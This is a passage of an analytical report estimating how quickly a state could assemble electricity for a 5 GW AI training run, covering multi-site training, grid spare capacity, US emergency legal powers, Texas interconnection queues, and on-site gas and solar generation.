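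speed = *kt* ÷ (*kt* + *T*)

With an assumed step of 10 seconds, the formula gives:

| Bandwidth of each site's link | Exchange every step | Every 10 steps | Every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabit a second | 24% | 76% | 97% |
| 10 terabits a second | 76% | 97% | over 99% |
| 100 terabits a second | 97% | over 99% | over 99% |

A modern pair of fibres can carry tens of terabits a second, so a state that controls the fibre could achieve the cases on the right-hand side of the table. The model size and step time are only illustrative. Real systems can also compress updates or send them while the chips keep computing, which would help the slow cases. But the table doesn't account for the copies drifting apart when they wait longer between exchanges, which makes the merged model learn less from each FLOP.

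Some developers already train a single model across several sites. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra in several data centres, which exchanged updates at every step. Mehboob and Zink add that Google now spreads its largest runs over several metropolitan areas, and that Microsoft has linked data centres in different US states over dedicated fibre, in what it calls an "AI superfactory". On a much smaller scale, the start-up Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model in 2024 on machines on three continents. None of these runs came near 5 GW. In October 2025, Epoch AI outlined a 10 GW run split among a dozen sites spread across thousands of kilometres. It expected developers to build multi-gigawatt sites before trying this, but a state in a hurry might not be able to build such sites first.

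PowerScale (Mehboob and Zink, July 2026) is a design for training across many sites that are each short of power. It groups the sites into regional clusters by distance and available power. Sites in a cluster exchange updates often and wait for one another, which adds little overhead because they are close together. Each cluster then sends one combined update to a global centre whenever it is ready, and the centre gives older updates less weight. Clusters exchange updates less often as training goes on and the updates get smaller.

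The test simulated 100 sites between 100 and 10,000 miles from the centre, each with between 10 and 100 percent of its full power available. To reach the same accuracy, PowerScale used 3.9 times less energy than the standard method, in which every site reports to one centre in every round. It used 2.4 times less than PowerTrip, an earlier system that picks the best sites to include, and trained in about the same time. Letting clusters report when ready, instead of making them wait for one another, cut training time by 31 percent.

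These results are weak evidence of how fast a frontier run would go. The main test trained a small image classifier, and the saving over the standard method fell to 1.65-fold on a text task. Most of the gain came from replacing 100 long-distance links with a few, and a state with five or ten sites would have few links to replace. The grouping rule is more useful. Choosing clusters by distance alone used 30 percent more energy than choosing them by distance and power together, because a site short of power slowed the others in its cluster. In the 5 GW case, if each of five sites did an equal share of the work and one could run at only half power, the whole run would go at half speed. To avoid this, the state would have to give that site less data or replace it.

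### Spare capacity on the grid

A state that takes over working data centres needs no extra electricity, but it may also own chips that have no power. If chips take three months to start running after they are sold, as Epoch AI estimates, about 4 million H100-equivalents worldwide were sold but not yet running at the end of 2025. Together they would draw about 5 GW. Most were probably waiting for installation. If a lack of power is keeping such chips idle, the existing grid may be able to supply them without new power stations.

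Utilities build the grid to meet demand on the hottest afternoon or coldest morning of the year. The US grid uses only about 53 percent of its capacity on average, which leaves many plants and lines partly idle most of the time. A customer that agrees to cut its consumption in the few hours when demand peaks can use that idle capacity the rest of the time, usually through a non-firm connection.

Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 how much new load the United States could add on these terms. They took hourly demand on the country's largest regional grids and treated each grid's past seasonal peaks as the most it could serve. They then added a constant new load and counted how often the total went above those peaks. Long and Lee report the results:

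| Share of its yearly electricity that the new load gives up | New load the grids could serve | Hours lost a year, if each were a full shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 22 |
| 1% | 126 GW | 88 |

The cuts would last 1.7 to 2.5 hours on average, and in 88 percent of the affected hours the new load could keep at least half its power. Developers save a training run's progress regularly, so it can stop and resume with little loss. If the cuts were spread evenly over the year, a 100-day run would lose about six hours at the 0.25 percent level. A run that started in March or September could avoid most of the summer and winter peaks and might lose even less.

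CSIS found effectively no spare capacity in the United States. This is compatible with the Duke researchers' finding because CSIS counted the dependable plants available at peak demand, while the Duke researchers counted the hours when demand is below the peak.

The Duke method treats each regional grid as a single pool, with no limit on what individual lines can carry. In practice, a grid may have 10 GW to spare while the line and transformer beside a particular data centre are already full. A 1 GW site that wanted to grow to 5 GW would need several more high-voltage circuits, even if power stations had plenty of unused capacity. The spare capacity therefore suits a state that spreads its extra chips over many sites with some room on their connections. Ostrovsky also argues that if the 76 GW were easy to use, data centres would already be using it.

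### What governments can order

A state would need legal powers to redirect electricity from existing uses, because power companies will not cut off gigawatts of paying customers at a minister's request. In early 1974 Britain rationed electricity to save coal, limiting most businesses to three consecutive days of it a week, and in August 2022 the Chinese province of Sichuan closed factories during a drought to keep power for households. A state attempting a breakout would instead take electricity from the public and give it to one industrial user.

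Five gigawatts is only about 1 percent of average US demand, and about 4 percent of the 120 GW that Ostrovsky gives for American industry. But the customers who lose power have to be on the same part of the grid as the data centre that gains it.

In the United States the main instrument is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, and require companies to accept national defence orders and fill them ahead of other customers' orders. Berg and Ho note that the government invoked it more than 100 times during the COVID-19 pandemic, and that the Manhattan Project had a similar priority rating, AAA. They propose using it to move a national project to the front of the queue for power equipment. It might be more useful for redirection, because the government could place a priority order for computing time and have its run go ahead of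 other cloud customers' work without any change to the grid.

Berg and Ho also write that the act lets the government requisition power plants. That looks wrong, because Congress let the act's requisition powers lapse in 1953 and later repealed them. The president would have to rely on the act's priorities and allocation powers, most of which expire unless Congress renews them. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, so a president who took over data centres without such authority would face the same objection.

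The Federal Power Act covers electricity more directly. Under section 202(c), the energy secretary can order temporary connections, generation and deliveries of power during a war, or in an emergency such as a shortage or a sudden rise in demand. In 2025 the Department of Energy used this section to keep the Campbell coal plant in Michigan open past its planned closing date. An administration could do the same for old plants near a data centre. But an order that conflicts with environmental law lasts at most 90 days unless the department renews it, so a 100-day run would need at least one renewal. An order also cannot add capacity to a full power line.

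Neither law clearly allows the federal government to cut off homes and factories to power a training run. Utilities and state regulators mostly decide which customers lose power first, and they would probably challenge such an order in court. The least contested route is to reassign computing inside data centres that already have power, because this doesn't affect anyone else's supply.

### How soon the 5 GW run could start

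The state has to order the owners to hand over capacity, clear existing work off the chips, connect the sites and prepare the training software. It can do much of this at the same time, so the total time depends on the slowest step. Clearing the chips should take days or weeks, but connecting them is harder. If the sites belong to one or two companies that already train across locations, the fibre and most of the software exist. Otherwise the state needs new equipment at both ends of each link, and possibly new cable routes. It may also have to make different kinds of chip work together, since Google and Amazon use their own designs alongside Nvidia's.

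Preparing the software could take longest. Berg and Ho warn that developers usually need scaling experiments and trial runs before a much larger run, and suggest this may partly explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer than expected. Skipping the trials for a run 28 times the size of Grok 3 would save time but risk failure.

There is no record of a state doing this, so any estimate of how long it would take is a judgement. xAI built its first 100,000-chip data centre in Memphis in just over four months, and linking existing sites should not take much longer than building one from nothing. Four months is a reasonable central estimate. Two months seems possible if one company already runs the sites as a single network, and a year or more is likely if the state has to lay new fibre.

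If the spread-out run loses 10 percent of its speed, it will take about 111 days instead of 100. The state would then finish 5.5 to 8 months after the decision, or about 16 months after it if the state had to lay fibre first. A rival would see little of this from outside, because the buildings and their total power would hardly change.

The state could also use only two of its 1 GW sites, which would mean building just one link and diverting a fifth of its capacity. The run would take about eight and a half months to complete the same FLOP. Even with only one month of preparation, it would finish a month or two later than the central estimate for five sites. Using all 10 GW would shorten the run to about 55 days, but it would stop every other use of AI in the country and require linking at least ten sites. A run that drew more than 10 GW would need new supply.

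## How long a new grid connection takes

In the 5 GW case, no existing site draws more than 1 GW. To do the whole run in one place, the state has to add at least 4 GW of supply there, usually from the grid. The wait for a grid connection is partly administrative (studies, negotiations and time in a queue) and partly construction. A government can shorten the administrative part by decree, but it has much less control over how long a factory takes to deliver a transformer.

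### From request to energisation

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that supplies about 90 percent of the state's electricity. Its *Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025) defines a large load as a site with a peak demand of 75 MW or more.

A developer planning a 1 GW data centre first applies to the company that owns the nearby high-voltage lines. The developer specifies how much power it wants and when, and submits a schedule for reaching 1 GW in stages. ERCOT and the line company then decide which other planned loads to include in the system study.

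In the study, engineers simulate the grid with the new site attached and look for lines that would overload, including when another line or a power station is out of service. They also check how voltage behaves in the seconds after a fault and whether existing circuit breakers could interrupt a short circuit. If the grid cannot carry the full 1 GW, the study lists the upgrades needed and how much the site can draw before they are finished. Until 2026 the line companies ran these studies one project at a time, and ERCOT had up to 30 business days to comment on each draft and ten to review the final version. ERCOT now studies projects in batches. The first, Batch Zero, was due to run from September 2026 to 9 April 2027, according to ERCOT's *Batch Zero Interconnection Study Scope* (2026).

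Texas makes large customers pay for most of the grid upgrades they need. *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), a presentation by ERCOT's chief executive to the state senate, also lists a deposit of $50,000 per megawatt for projects that need a batch study, which comes to $50 million for 1 GW. That is small beside the roughly $30 billion cost of a gigawatt of AI data centres, but it should deter a speculator who has only an option on some land.

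Under the 2025 rules, the developer then has 180 days to sign the agreements, post the money and tell the line company to start building. The line company generally does not start before that, so construction waits until the study is done unless somebody agrees to spend money early.

Before the site can draw power, ERCOT adds it to the model its operators use, checks its meters and includes it in a quarterly stability assessment. The assessment of 1 August 2026 covered sites expected to start drawing power in the first quarter of 2027, so this step takes roughly five to eight months, though it can overlap with the end of construction. The amount of power the site may draw then rises as each upgrade enters service.

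| Step for a 1 GW data centre | Usual duration | What can overlap with it |
|---|---|---|
| Request and scope of study | 1 to 3 months | Site design, land purchase |
| System study and cost allocation | 7 to 9 months | Equipment orders, permits |
| Agreement and deposit | 1 to 6 months | Equipment orders, permits |
| Substation and transformers | 18 to 36 months | Construction of the data centre |
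| New long-distance lines, if needed | 4 to 8 years | Substation work |
| Final checks | 5 to 8 months | End of construction |

The rows for the study, agreement and final checks follow Texas's rules and calendar, and the other rows are estimates based on ordinary practice. If existing lines are strong enough, the steps take from a little over two years to four and a half years in total. A developer that orders its transformers on the first day can save up to a year and a half, but risks paying for equipment it cannot use. If the site needs a new long-distance line, the total is roughly five to nine years.

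Developers hope for much shorter waits. Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*, reports that companies typically ask for a gigawatt within two years. She interviewed Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh, who expects 50 to 60 percent of data centre projects to miss their one-to-two-year targets.

### Two separate queues

The five-year wait most often quoted for grid connections is an approximate figure for power stations. American power projects that came online in 2025 took a median of five years from requesting a connection to operating commercially, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory research that Osmonbekov cites. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) puts the median at under 20 months in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Projects that signed a connection agreement in 2023 had waited a median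 of 34 months for it, which leaves very roughly 21 months for construction and testing.

Data centres join a different queue, with different studies and rules. Records of their waiting times cover a much shorter period, because ERCOT began tracking large loads centrally only in 2022. The five-year median may therefore greatly overstate or understate a data centre's wait.

In Texas the two queues are almost the same size, so they are easy to confuse. At the end of June 2026, developers had asked ERCOT to connect 463 GW of generation, 72 percent of it solar farms and batteries. They had also asked it to supply about 474 GW of large loads, about 90 percent of it for data centres.

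If the grid has no spare dependable capacity, a data centre still has to wait for a new power station, which must go through the slower generator queue.

### What the 474 GW in Texas consists of

The large-load queue at ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. By the summer of 2026 it had reached 474 GW, more than five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever served. ERCOT's documents confirm the 474 GW and show that little of it is running.

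| Large loads in Texas, mid-2026 | GW |
|---|---|
| All requests, June | 474 |
| Eligible for the Batch Zero study, late July | about 205 |
| Approved to energise, July | 9.5 |
| Sum of each site's highest draw in July | 4.4 |

The last two figures come from ERCOT's monthly overview for July (ERCOT, 2026). Only about 2 percent of the requested load had approval to energise, and those sites were drawing less than half of their approved power. The 4.4 GW figure is a little high as a measure of demand because it adds peaks that sites reached at different times. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* reports 5.9 GW of "observed energised" load in April. That figure is higher because ERCOT counts each site's all-time peak in that category, even if the site has since cut back.

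Many of the requests will never become data centres. Applying has cost little compared with the value of a good place in the queue, so developers applied before they had customers, and some applied for the same project in several places. When the queue was less than half its present size, Henry, an engineer at the state's reliability monitor, wrote in *Large Load Update* that 80 projects were each asking for more than 1 GW. ERCOT's preliminary forecast in April 2026 put peak demand at 368 GW in 2032, but Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze*, reports that ERCOT's chief executive and the chairman of the state's utility regulator expected less growth than projected.

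These phantom projects slow down the real ones. Each study has to assume that certain earlier projects will be built, along with the upgrades they pay for. When an earlier project drops out, engineers may have to redo the later studies, and the later projects may inherit the cost of the upgrades. In an extreme case, a restudy raised the upgrade bill of a 242 MW wind farm from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm was already running. Generator developers have withdrawn 72 percent of their requests since 2000. If large loads in Texas dropped out at the same rate, about 133 GW would remain, still far more than the grid's record demand. Either the withdrawal rate for these loads must be higher, or most of the projects will connect long after the dates they requested.

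The rules for Batch Zero removed some speculative projects. To enter, a project needed an existing study and a working computer model of how its equipment would behave during a fault. Projects totaling about 274 GW lacked a qualifying study, and projects totaling another 20 GW never sent a model. An excluded project isn't necessarily speculative, because a serious developer that applied in the spring may have been too late.

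### The pause in Texas

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre trying to connect to the Texas grid. Later that month ERCOT (2026) told the state's regulator that it had stopped giving large data centres and cryptocurrency mines approval to energise, and had put off sorting the projects in Batch Zero. Seventeen sites due to start by the end of the year had completed every ERCOT step except this approval. Together they planned to draw 6.6 GW within five years, more than all the large loads ERCOT had observed in operation by April.

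ERCOT let sites between 25 and 75 MW continue during the pause. In April there were 157 such projects, with a combined 8.8 GW. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) said that sites powered only by their own plants, and those in the roughly 50 counties outside ERCOT's grid, might also avoid the pause. In September Abbott extended it to environmental permits for data centres.

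The permit freeze ended in mid-November, before ERCOT had published any findings. Abbott had lost the election of 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who promised a moratorium of her own. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reported on 3 December that 95 percent of projects had answered the audit, and that ERCOT would finish it by 10 December and present it on 17 December. ERCOT had paused energisation until the checks were complete, so on that schedule even a finished site would have waited more than four months to be energised.

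The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, expects to miss the April 2027 date for its Batch Zero study results, according to the financial news service Octus. In July 2026, New York stopped issuing certain environmental permits for new hyperscale data centres for up to a year.

A government attempting a breakout would presumably exempt its own site from such a pause. But in a federal country, the national government may first have to overcome objections from a state governor or a regulator. As Texas shows, a place that welcomed data centres can quickly turn against them.

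### Transformers, breakers and lines

A substation for a gigawatt-scale site needs several large transformers, each weighing hundreds of tonnes and usually built to order. Buyers in the United States have recently waited two to three years for the largest units, and often as long for high-voltage circuit breakers. ERCOT classes equipment that takes at least 18 months to arrive as "long-lead", and a Batch Zero project may have to declare that it has dealt with those orders if it wants its power treated as already committed. *Powering the Digital Economy* (Kauf, 2026), a presentation for the International Energy Agency, lists transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines among the bottlenecks to data centres, on a timeline that runs to six years.

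Most of the wait for a transformer is probably spent in the factory's queue, because building one takes less time than filling the earlier orders. A state with priority over other buyers could therefore move to the front, provided the factory is on its own territory or an ally's. It could also take transformers from half-finished substations elsewhere. Neither option requires a new factory, though both would delay the utilities that lose the equipment.

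New power lines are harder to speed up. Before it can put up towers, the builder needs a route, permits, and either the consent of many landowners or a court order in its place. In 2008 Texas approved a network of lines to carry wind power from the west of the state to its cities, and the builders finished about 3,600 miles of it by early 2014. That was fast by American standards, and the project had strong political support and crossed mostly open country.

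Utilities also "got out of practice" during the long stretch of flat demand, grid consultant Rob Gramlich told Osmonbekov. In a survey that Works in Progress cites, power plant developers named transmission construction as the main cause of project delays.

A 5 GW site could also disconnect suddenly, a problem that more transmission lines would not solve. Power supplies in data centres tend to disconnect when the grid voltage dips, even during dips that other equipment tolerates. Grids keep reserves for the sudden loss of one or two large reactors, at 1 to 1.6 GW each. If a 5 GW site disconnected within a second, the generators would have a surplus several times the output of one such reactor, and the grid's frequency would jump. The grid operator would probably require batteries, or require the site to be split into sections that cannot all disconnect at once. Developers already struggle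 with the simpler task of describing their equipment. By August 2026, ERCOT had reviewed 290 of their computer models and found only about 18 percent acceptable at first submission.

### What the reforms have changed

In October 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states, to consider new rules for loads above 20 MW. FERC asked for comments on whether customers that agree to cut their demand when the grid is short of power should get faster connection studies, perhaps within 60 days, and whether large loads should pay the full cost of the upgrades they need.

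On 18 June 2026, FERC issued show-cause orders requiring the regional grid operators to defend their existing rules or change them, rather than writing a single national rule. This approach lets each operator draft its own terms and limits the risk of lawsuits, according to the law firm Willkie's summary, *FERC directs grid operators to reform procedures for large loads* (2026). MISO, which operates the grid between Louisiana and Minnesota, responded in July with plans for a faster study process for large loads and a non-firm service, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queue Update*. These changes are too recent to have shortened any measured wait. They mostly leave out Texas, whose grid is largely separate from its neighbours' and outside FERC's control.

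Texas's Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law, requires large customers to prove that they control their site, disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in the state, and accept disconnection in an emergency. The queue still more than doubled between November 2025 and June 2026, probably because ERCOT's detailed rules did not take effect until July 2026. The new rules make the queue more accurate, but they may not make it faster for newcomers, at least at first. ERCOT expects to open applications for the next batch in summer 2027 and to publish the transmission plan for Batch Zero that autumn. If the next batch follows the same timetable as Batch Zero, a 1 GW project that missed Batch Zero would get its study results in spring 2028 and its transmission plan in autumn 2028, before any major line work began.

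Earlier reforms to the generator queue give some reason for doubt. Grid operators raised deposits, required developers to show they had land and began studying projects in groups, but the backlog still grew, according to Works in Progress.

### Connecting before the upgrades finish

Non-firm connections save more time because they shorten the wait for construction. Grid operators plan for the failure of any one line. Suppose two lines that can each carry 2 GW run to a site and serve nobody else. A firm customer there can draw only 2 GW, because one line might fail. A non-firm customer can draw up to 4 GW years before a third line is built, as long as it drops to 2 GW almost at once when a line fails.

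Texas has long connected power stations on non-firm terms, meaning their output can be cut when local lines are full. Works in Progress credits this policy, called connect and manage, with much of the speed of the state's generator queue. Elsewhere, 87 percent of generator requests by capacity choose firm service, because non-firm plants lose the payments for being available at peak times. New batch rules from ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, include a similar option for large customers that agree to have their power cut on the same condition. PJM proposed a connect-and-manage scheme for large customers in January 2026.

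A training run still loses the work done since its last save if its power is cut at a bad time. In *Battery-Assisted Operation of Hyperscale AI Data Centers under Connect-and-Manage Interconnection Practices*, Lu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an on-site battery could cover the gaps. They simulated a data centre with 250 MW of computing equipment on a standard test grid, using electricity prices and demand from New South Wales and temperatures from Sydney. The grid operator changed the site's power limit through the day, and the site could shut down safely only once an hour. The battery could deliver 400 MW and store 400 megawatt-hours.

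On one badly congested day, the limit fell to zero for hours at a time. Without a battery, the site was idle for 7.75 hours. With the battery, it stopped for only four separate 15-minute periods and otherwise ran at about 83 percent of full speed while the limit was tight. The operator could also safely promise 38 percent more computing a day ahead with the battery.

Over a month of simulated days, the battery cut the number of days when the site fell short of its promised work from 17 to 5. This overstates the benefit, because the average shortfall without the battery was only about 0.05 percent of the promised work. The 38 percent gain matters more, but it depends on a crowded grid. When the researchers raised line capacity by 40 percent or more, a bigger battery added almost nothing.

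The simulated grid is also much harsher than the one most sites would face. In the Duke University estimates described earlier, new loads gave up the equivalent of 22 to 88 hours of power a year, about as much as the simulated site lost in three to eleven bad days. On a grid like the one in those estimates, a non-firm site would hardly need a battery to replace lost energy, though it might still need one to keep running through the first minutes of a cut. At the ratio in the simulation, a 4 GW expansion would need about 5 GWh of storage. Texas batteries had discharged at up to 8.6 GW by October 2025, so the industry can build at that scale, but a single customer would be asking for a large share of that capacity.

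### Adding 4 GW in the 5 GW case

The state would need four gigawatts at one site, about two-thirds of all the large load that ERCOT had observed in operation by April 2026. The connection would require two or more high-voltage circuits and perhaps four to eight large transformers, plus spares.

| Stage | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Studies, cost allocation, agreement | 3 months, by government order | 18 months |
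| Substation, transformers and breakers | 21 months, with diverted equipment | 36 months, alongside the lines |
| Lines | Short links, alongside the substation | 60 months |
| Final checks | Overlap with construction | Overlap with construction |
| Total | 24 months | 78 months |

The low estimate assumes that the site is close to a strong point on the grid and that the state accepts a non-firm connection. Part of the 4 GW might then be available within the first year or so. The high estimate assumes the ordinary queue and about as much line work as the Texas wind network took. Lawsuits over the route could delay the connection past eight years. Both estimates are judgements, since no one has yet connected a single 4 GW customer this way.

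Adding the 100-day run gives a breakout time of about 27 months in the low case and nearly seven years in the high case, if the chips and buildings are ready. Taking over existing data centres would take 5.5 to 8 months. A state that decided in December 2026 to break out would have its power in December 2028 on the low estimate, about when the largest commercial runs might reach 5 GW on EPRI's trend. On the high estimate, the power would arrive in mid-2033, when a run of that size would probably no longer give the state any lead.

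Location could change the estimate more than anything else. A large power station that is closing already has lines built to carry several gigawatts out, and a data centre next to it could use them to bring power in. Splitting the 4 GW among the state's existing sites would also help, although the run would then depend on the links between them. Controlling a transformer factory could shorten the substation work by a year or more.

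All of this assumes that the grid has 4 GW of generation to send down the new lines. If it does not, the state must also build power stations or take electricity from other customers, and the wait for gas turbines could then determine when the power arrives.

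## How fast on-site generation can stand in for the grid

The state in the 5 GW case can avoid most of the wait for a grid connection by building power stations beside its data centre. It then needs no long-distance line or place in the queue. But it has to obtain generators, fuel and permits, and it gives up the backup that a large grid provides.

### The generators on offer

Most on-site plants for data centres run on natural gas, and nearly all of them are in the United States. A gas turbine is essentially a jet engine that turns a generator. The largest turbines usually go into combined-cycle plants, which use the hot exhaust to raise steam for a second turbine. These plants get the most electricity out of the gas but take the longest to build. Smaller turbines, some derived from aircraft engines, are less efficient but can arrive on trailers. Other plants use piston engines similar to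 those in ships and lorries, or fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity by a chemical reaction without burning it.

| Option | Size of one unit | Time to first power | Cost | Fuel and permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbines | 200 MW or more | 4 to 6 years | $1,450 to $1,650 per kW | Pipeline gas; full air permit |
| Small and aircraft-derived turbines | 5 to 100 MW | Months if rented, 1.5 to 3 years if new | $2,000 to $2,500 per kW | Gas or liquid fuel; air permit, noise limits |
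| Piston engines | 2 to 20 MW | 1 to 2.5 years | Up to $3,500 per kW | Gas or diesel; air permit, noise limits |
| Fuel cells | Under 1 MW, installed in rows | 6 months to 2 years | Up to $3,500 per kW | Pipeline gas; lighter air permit |
| Solar panels with batteries | Any size | About 2 years | $0.21 to $0.61 per kWh | No fuel; large areas of land |
| New small reactors | Up to about 300 MW | 2030 to mid-2030s | Unproven | Uranium; nuclear licence |

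The turbine costs come from the International Energy Agency's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026). The times for rented turbines, engines and fuel cells are estimates based on recent projects and ordinary practice. A buyer who wants several gigawatts at once would wait longer.

New reactors would come too late for the 5 GW case. Technology companies have agreements for 45 GW of small reactors, but the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* describes these as conditional, and the agency expects the first reactors around 2030. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* reports that 12 small reactors that Amazon hopes to buy power from may not run until the mid-2030s.

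A state could instead put its data centre beside a power station that already runs. Amazon plans a 1,200 MW site next to the Comanche Peak nuclear plant in Texas that would reach full power by 2032. The state wouldn't have to build a generator, but the grid's other customers would lose that power.

### xAI in Memphis and Southaven

xAI's first Memphis data centre is the best test of how quickly on-site power can arrive. The company opened it in 2024 in a disused appliance factory, when the local grid could supply only a small part of what it needed. It rented gas turbines on trailers and was training models within months. The IEA describes a site in Tennessee, evidently this one, as the largest data centre so far to use on-site generation as its main source of electricity. The site had more than 400 MW of turbines in 2024 and 2025. xAI scaled them down when a 150 MW grid connection came online,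 along with 150 MW of batteries.

xAI gained some of this speed by running turbines before it had air permits for them, on the argument that they were temporary. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a non-profit legal group, counted 35 turbines in aerial photographs, with a combined capacity of about 420 MW. xAI had applied for permits for 15. The county health department approved those 15, with 247 MW, in July 2025.

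xAI put the turbines for Colossus 2, its second and larger data centre, just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, on the site of a former power station. Mississippi's regulator let xAI run trailer-mounted turbines there for up to a year without an air permit. In March 2026 the state's permit board approved 41 permanent turbines, totalling about 1.2 GW. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, has contested the turbines at both sites because of their pollution.

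Epoch AI's estimate of 946 MW of critical IT power at Colossus 2 implies a facility load of 1.1 to 1.3 GW. The site reached that size by the summer of 2026, about 16 months after xAI acquired the building, and the grid supplied part of the power.

A government could waive its own permits, so it could copy that part of xAI's approach. It would have more trouble than xAI did finding turbines, because xAI rented its turbines before most of its rivals wanted them. By late 2026 Anthropic was spending $3.4 billion on on-site turbines, according to TechRadar. At the IEA's prices, that sum would buy 1.4 to 2.3 GW.

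### Why the price of power hardly matters

On-site power usually costs more than grid power, but electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI chips. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, made this argument in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He says a combined-cycle plant costs about $1,500 per kilowatt, and a data centre could afford generators at up to $3,500. He puts the full cost of owning and running an H100 at $1.40 an hour over five years, which would rise to about $1.50 if the price of its electricity doubled.

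An H100 adds about 1.31 kW to a site's load, so an extra $2,000 per kilowatt adds about $2,600 per chip. Over five years (43,800 hours), that is 6 cents an hour before interest, or 9 cents with 50% more generators for backup. Patel says that some AI companies have paid $2.40 an hour to rent H100s, so they could easily absorb the extra cost.

If price hardly matters, buyers can turn to many more suppliers. Patel counts three manufacturers of combined-cycle turbines but 16 suppliers of gas-fired generators of all kinds, including makers of ship engines and fuel cells. He expects each of the main alternatives to supply tens of gigawatts by the end of the decade, and hundreds in total. His advice to buyers who cannot get efficient turbines is "Just be inefficient. It's fine." He concludes that chips rather than power will hold back AI in the United States, although he calls labour a "humongous"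 constraint.

Patel's cost argument is stronger than his supply argument, which relies largely on orders. A company can order a generator long before a factory has the capacity to build it, and many of the alternative suppliers are small. The IEA reports that Bloom Energy, the best-known maker of fuel cells for data centres, planned to reach 2 GW of annual output in 2026. Caterpillar's small-turbine business produced 1.2 GW in its best year.

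### Putting a price on delay

Newkirk and colleagues put the case for speed into a cost model, comparing four ways to power a data centre of 100,000 H100s, with a design load of about 131 MW, at 4,317 locations across the continental United States. Two options use solar panels and batteries with no grid connection. One of these distributes alternating current (AC), as ordinary data centres do. The other distributes direct current (DC), which panels and batteries produce and chips use, so it needs no inverters to convert the power to AC. The third option is a gas plant with diesel backup, and the fourth is a grid connection.

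For each location, the model calculates the data centre's demand in every hour of a typical year, including cooling. It then searches for the cheapest design that meets the full demand in at least 99 percent of hours. The grid was generally the cheapest option when delay was not counted. Gas plants get much cheaper per kilowatt-hour as they get bigger, and at this scale they cost less than solar in most places.

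The DC solar designs cost 18 percent less than the AC ones on average, a saving of about 9 cents per kilowatt-hour. In West Texas, DC power cost $0.27 per kilowatt-hour and AC power cost $0.33. The cost of solar depends mainly on the cloudiest five days of the year, because the batteries have to last through them. A dry site in Colorado and a foggy one in northern California get about the same sunlight over a year, but power cost $0.21 per kilowatt-hour in Colorado and $0.61 in California.

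The authors then add the value of the computing that the owner loses while waiting for power.

value of lost compute = idle chip-hours × hourly rental price

speed-adjusted cost of energy = present value of (capital + running costs + lost compute) ÷ present value of electricity delivered

The calculation uses a rental price of $2.40 per chip-hour and a discount rate of 7 percent. At that price, leaving 100,000 chips idle loses $2.1 billion a year in rent. The site would use roughly 0.9 TWh a year. If solar power costs $0.27 per kilowatt-hour and grid power about $0.06, solar adds a little under $200 million a year to the site's power bill. One year of delay therefore costs about as much as paying the extra for solar for 11 years.

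The cheapest option depends on how long each one takes to build. In the model, solar takes 24 months and a grid connection takes 2.5 to 5 years, depending on the region. Gas takes about four years, because turbines take 36 months to arrive and 30 percent of the construction work cannot start until then. On these assumptions, DC solar is cheapest in 85 percent of locations and the grid in the other 15 percent. If gas plants take only three years, DC solar is cheapest in 55 percent of locations, gas in 35 percent and the grid in 9 percent.

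The 85 percent is a share of the map, so it is not a forecast of where companies will build. Several of the assumptions also favour solar. The grid times come from the queue for power stations, which may be a poor guide to the wait for a data centre. The model leaves out piston engines, fuel cells and rented turbines, which can arrive sooner than the gas plants it includes. Newkirk and colleagues also assume that developers can get land without delay and that suppliers can deliver DC equipment at a scale that does not yet exist. However, they leave out the cost of grid upgrades, which makes the grid look cheaper than it is.

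The model also assumes that the owner already has the chips. A company that delayed buying chips until its power was ready would lose only its profit on them, about $1.00 per chip-hour on Patel's figures. Newkirk and colleagues find that, in the median location, solar beats the grid only if a chip-hour is worth more than $1.61. At $1.00, the grid would be the better choice in more than half of the locations. In a breakout, though, the state already has the chips or is racing to get them, and it probably values a month's lead far above the rental price. A state therefore has more reason than a company to prefer speed.

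Expanding solar to supply a data centre with a 4 GW design load would be hard in the same 24 months. The data centre would draw about 3.2 GW on average. Panels in a sunny place average about a quarter of their rated output, so the state would need at least 12.8 GW of them, and more to get through cloudy weather. At the model's 4.17 acres per megawatt, they would cover over 50,000 acres, or about 216 square kilometres. Running through a 14-hour winter night would take about 45 GWh of batteries. The panels alone would equal more than half of what the United States adds to its grid in a year.

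### The turbine backlog and two forecasts

Gas generators need far less land, but buyers now wait five years or more for the largest ones. The IEA reports that gas turbine orders in 2025 were the second highest on record, and the leading manufacturers can make only 50 to 60 GW a year. Data centres account for only part of the demand. American buyers ordered about 54 GW in 2025, about 10 percent of it to power data centres directly, and nearly 60 percent of worldwide orders came from outside the United States.

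Turbine manufacturers are expanding cautiously, mostly inside their existing factories. GE Vernova planned to reach 20 GW a year by mid-2026 and 24 GW by 2028. Siemens Energy plans to go from 17 GW a year in 2024 to 30 GW by 2028–2030. A government could shorten its wait by moving to the front of the queue. To supply a 4 GW load, it might need 5 to 7 GW of turbines, including spares, which is three to four months of GE Vernova's planned output.

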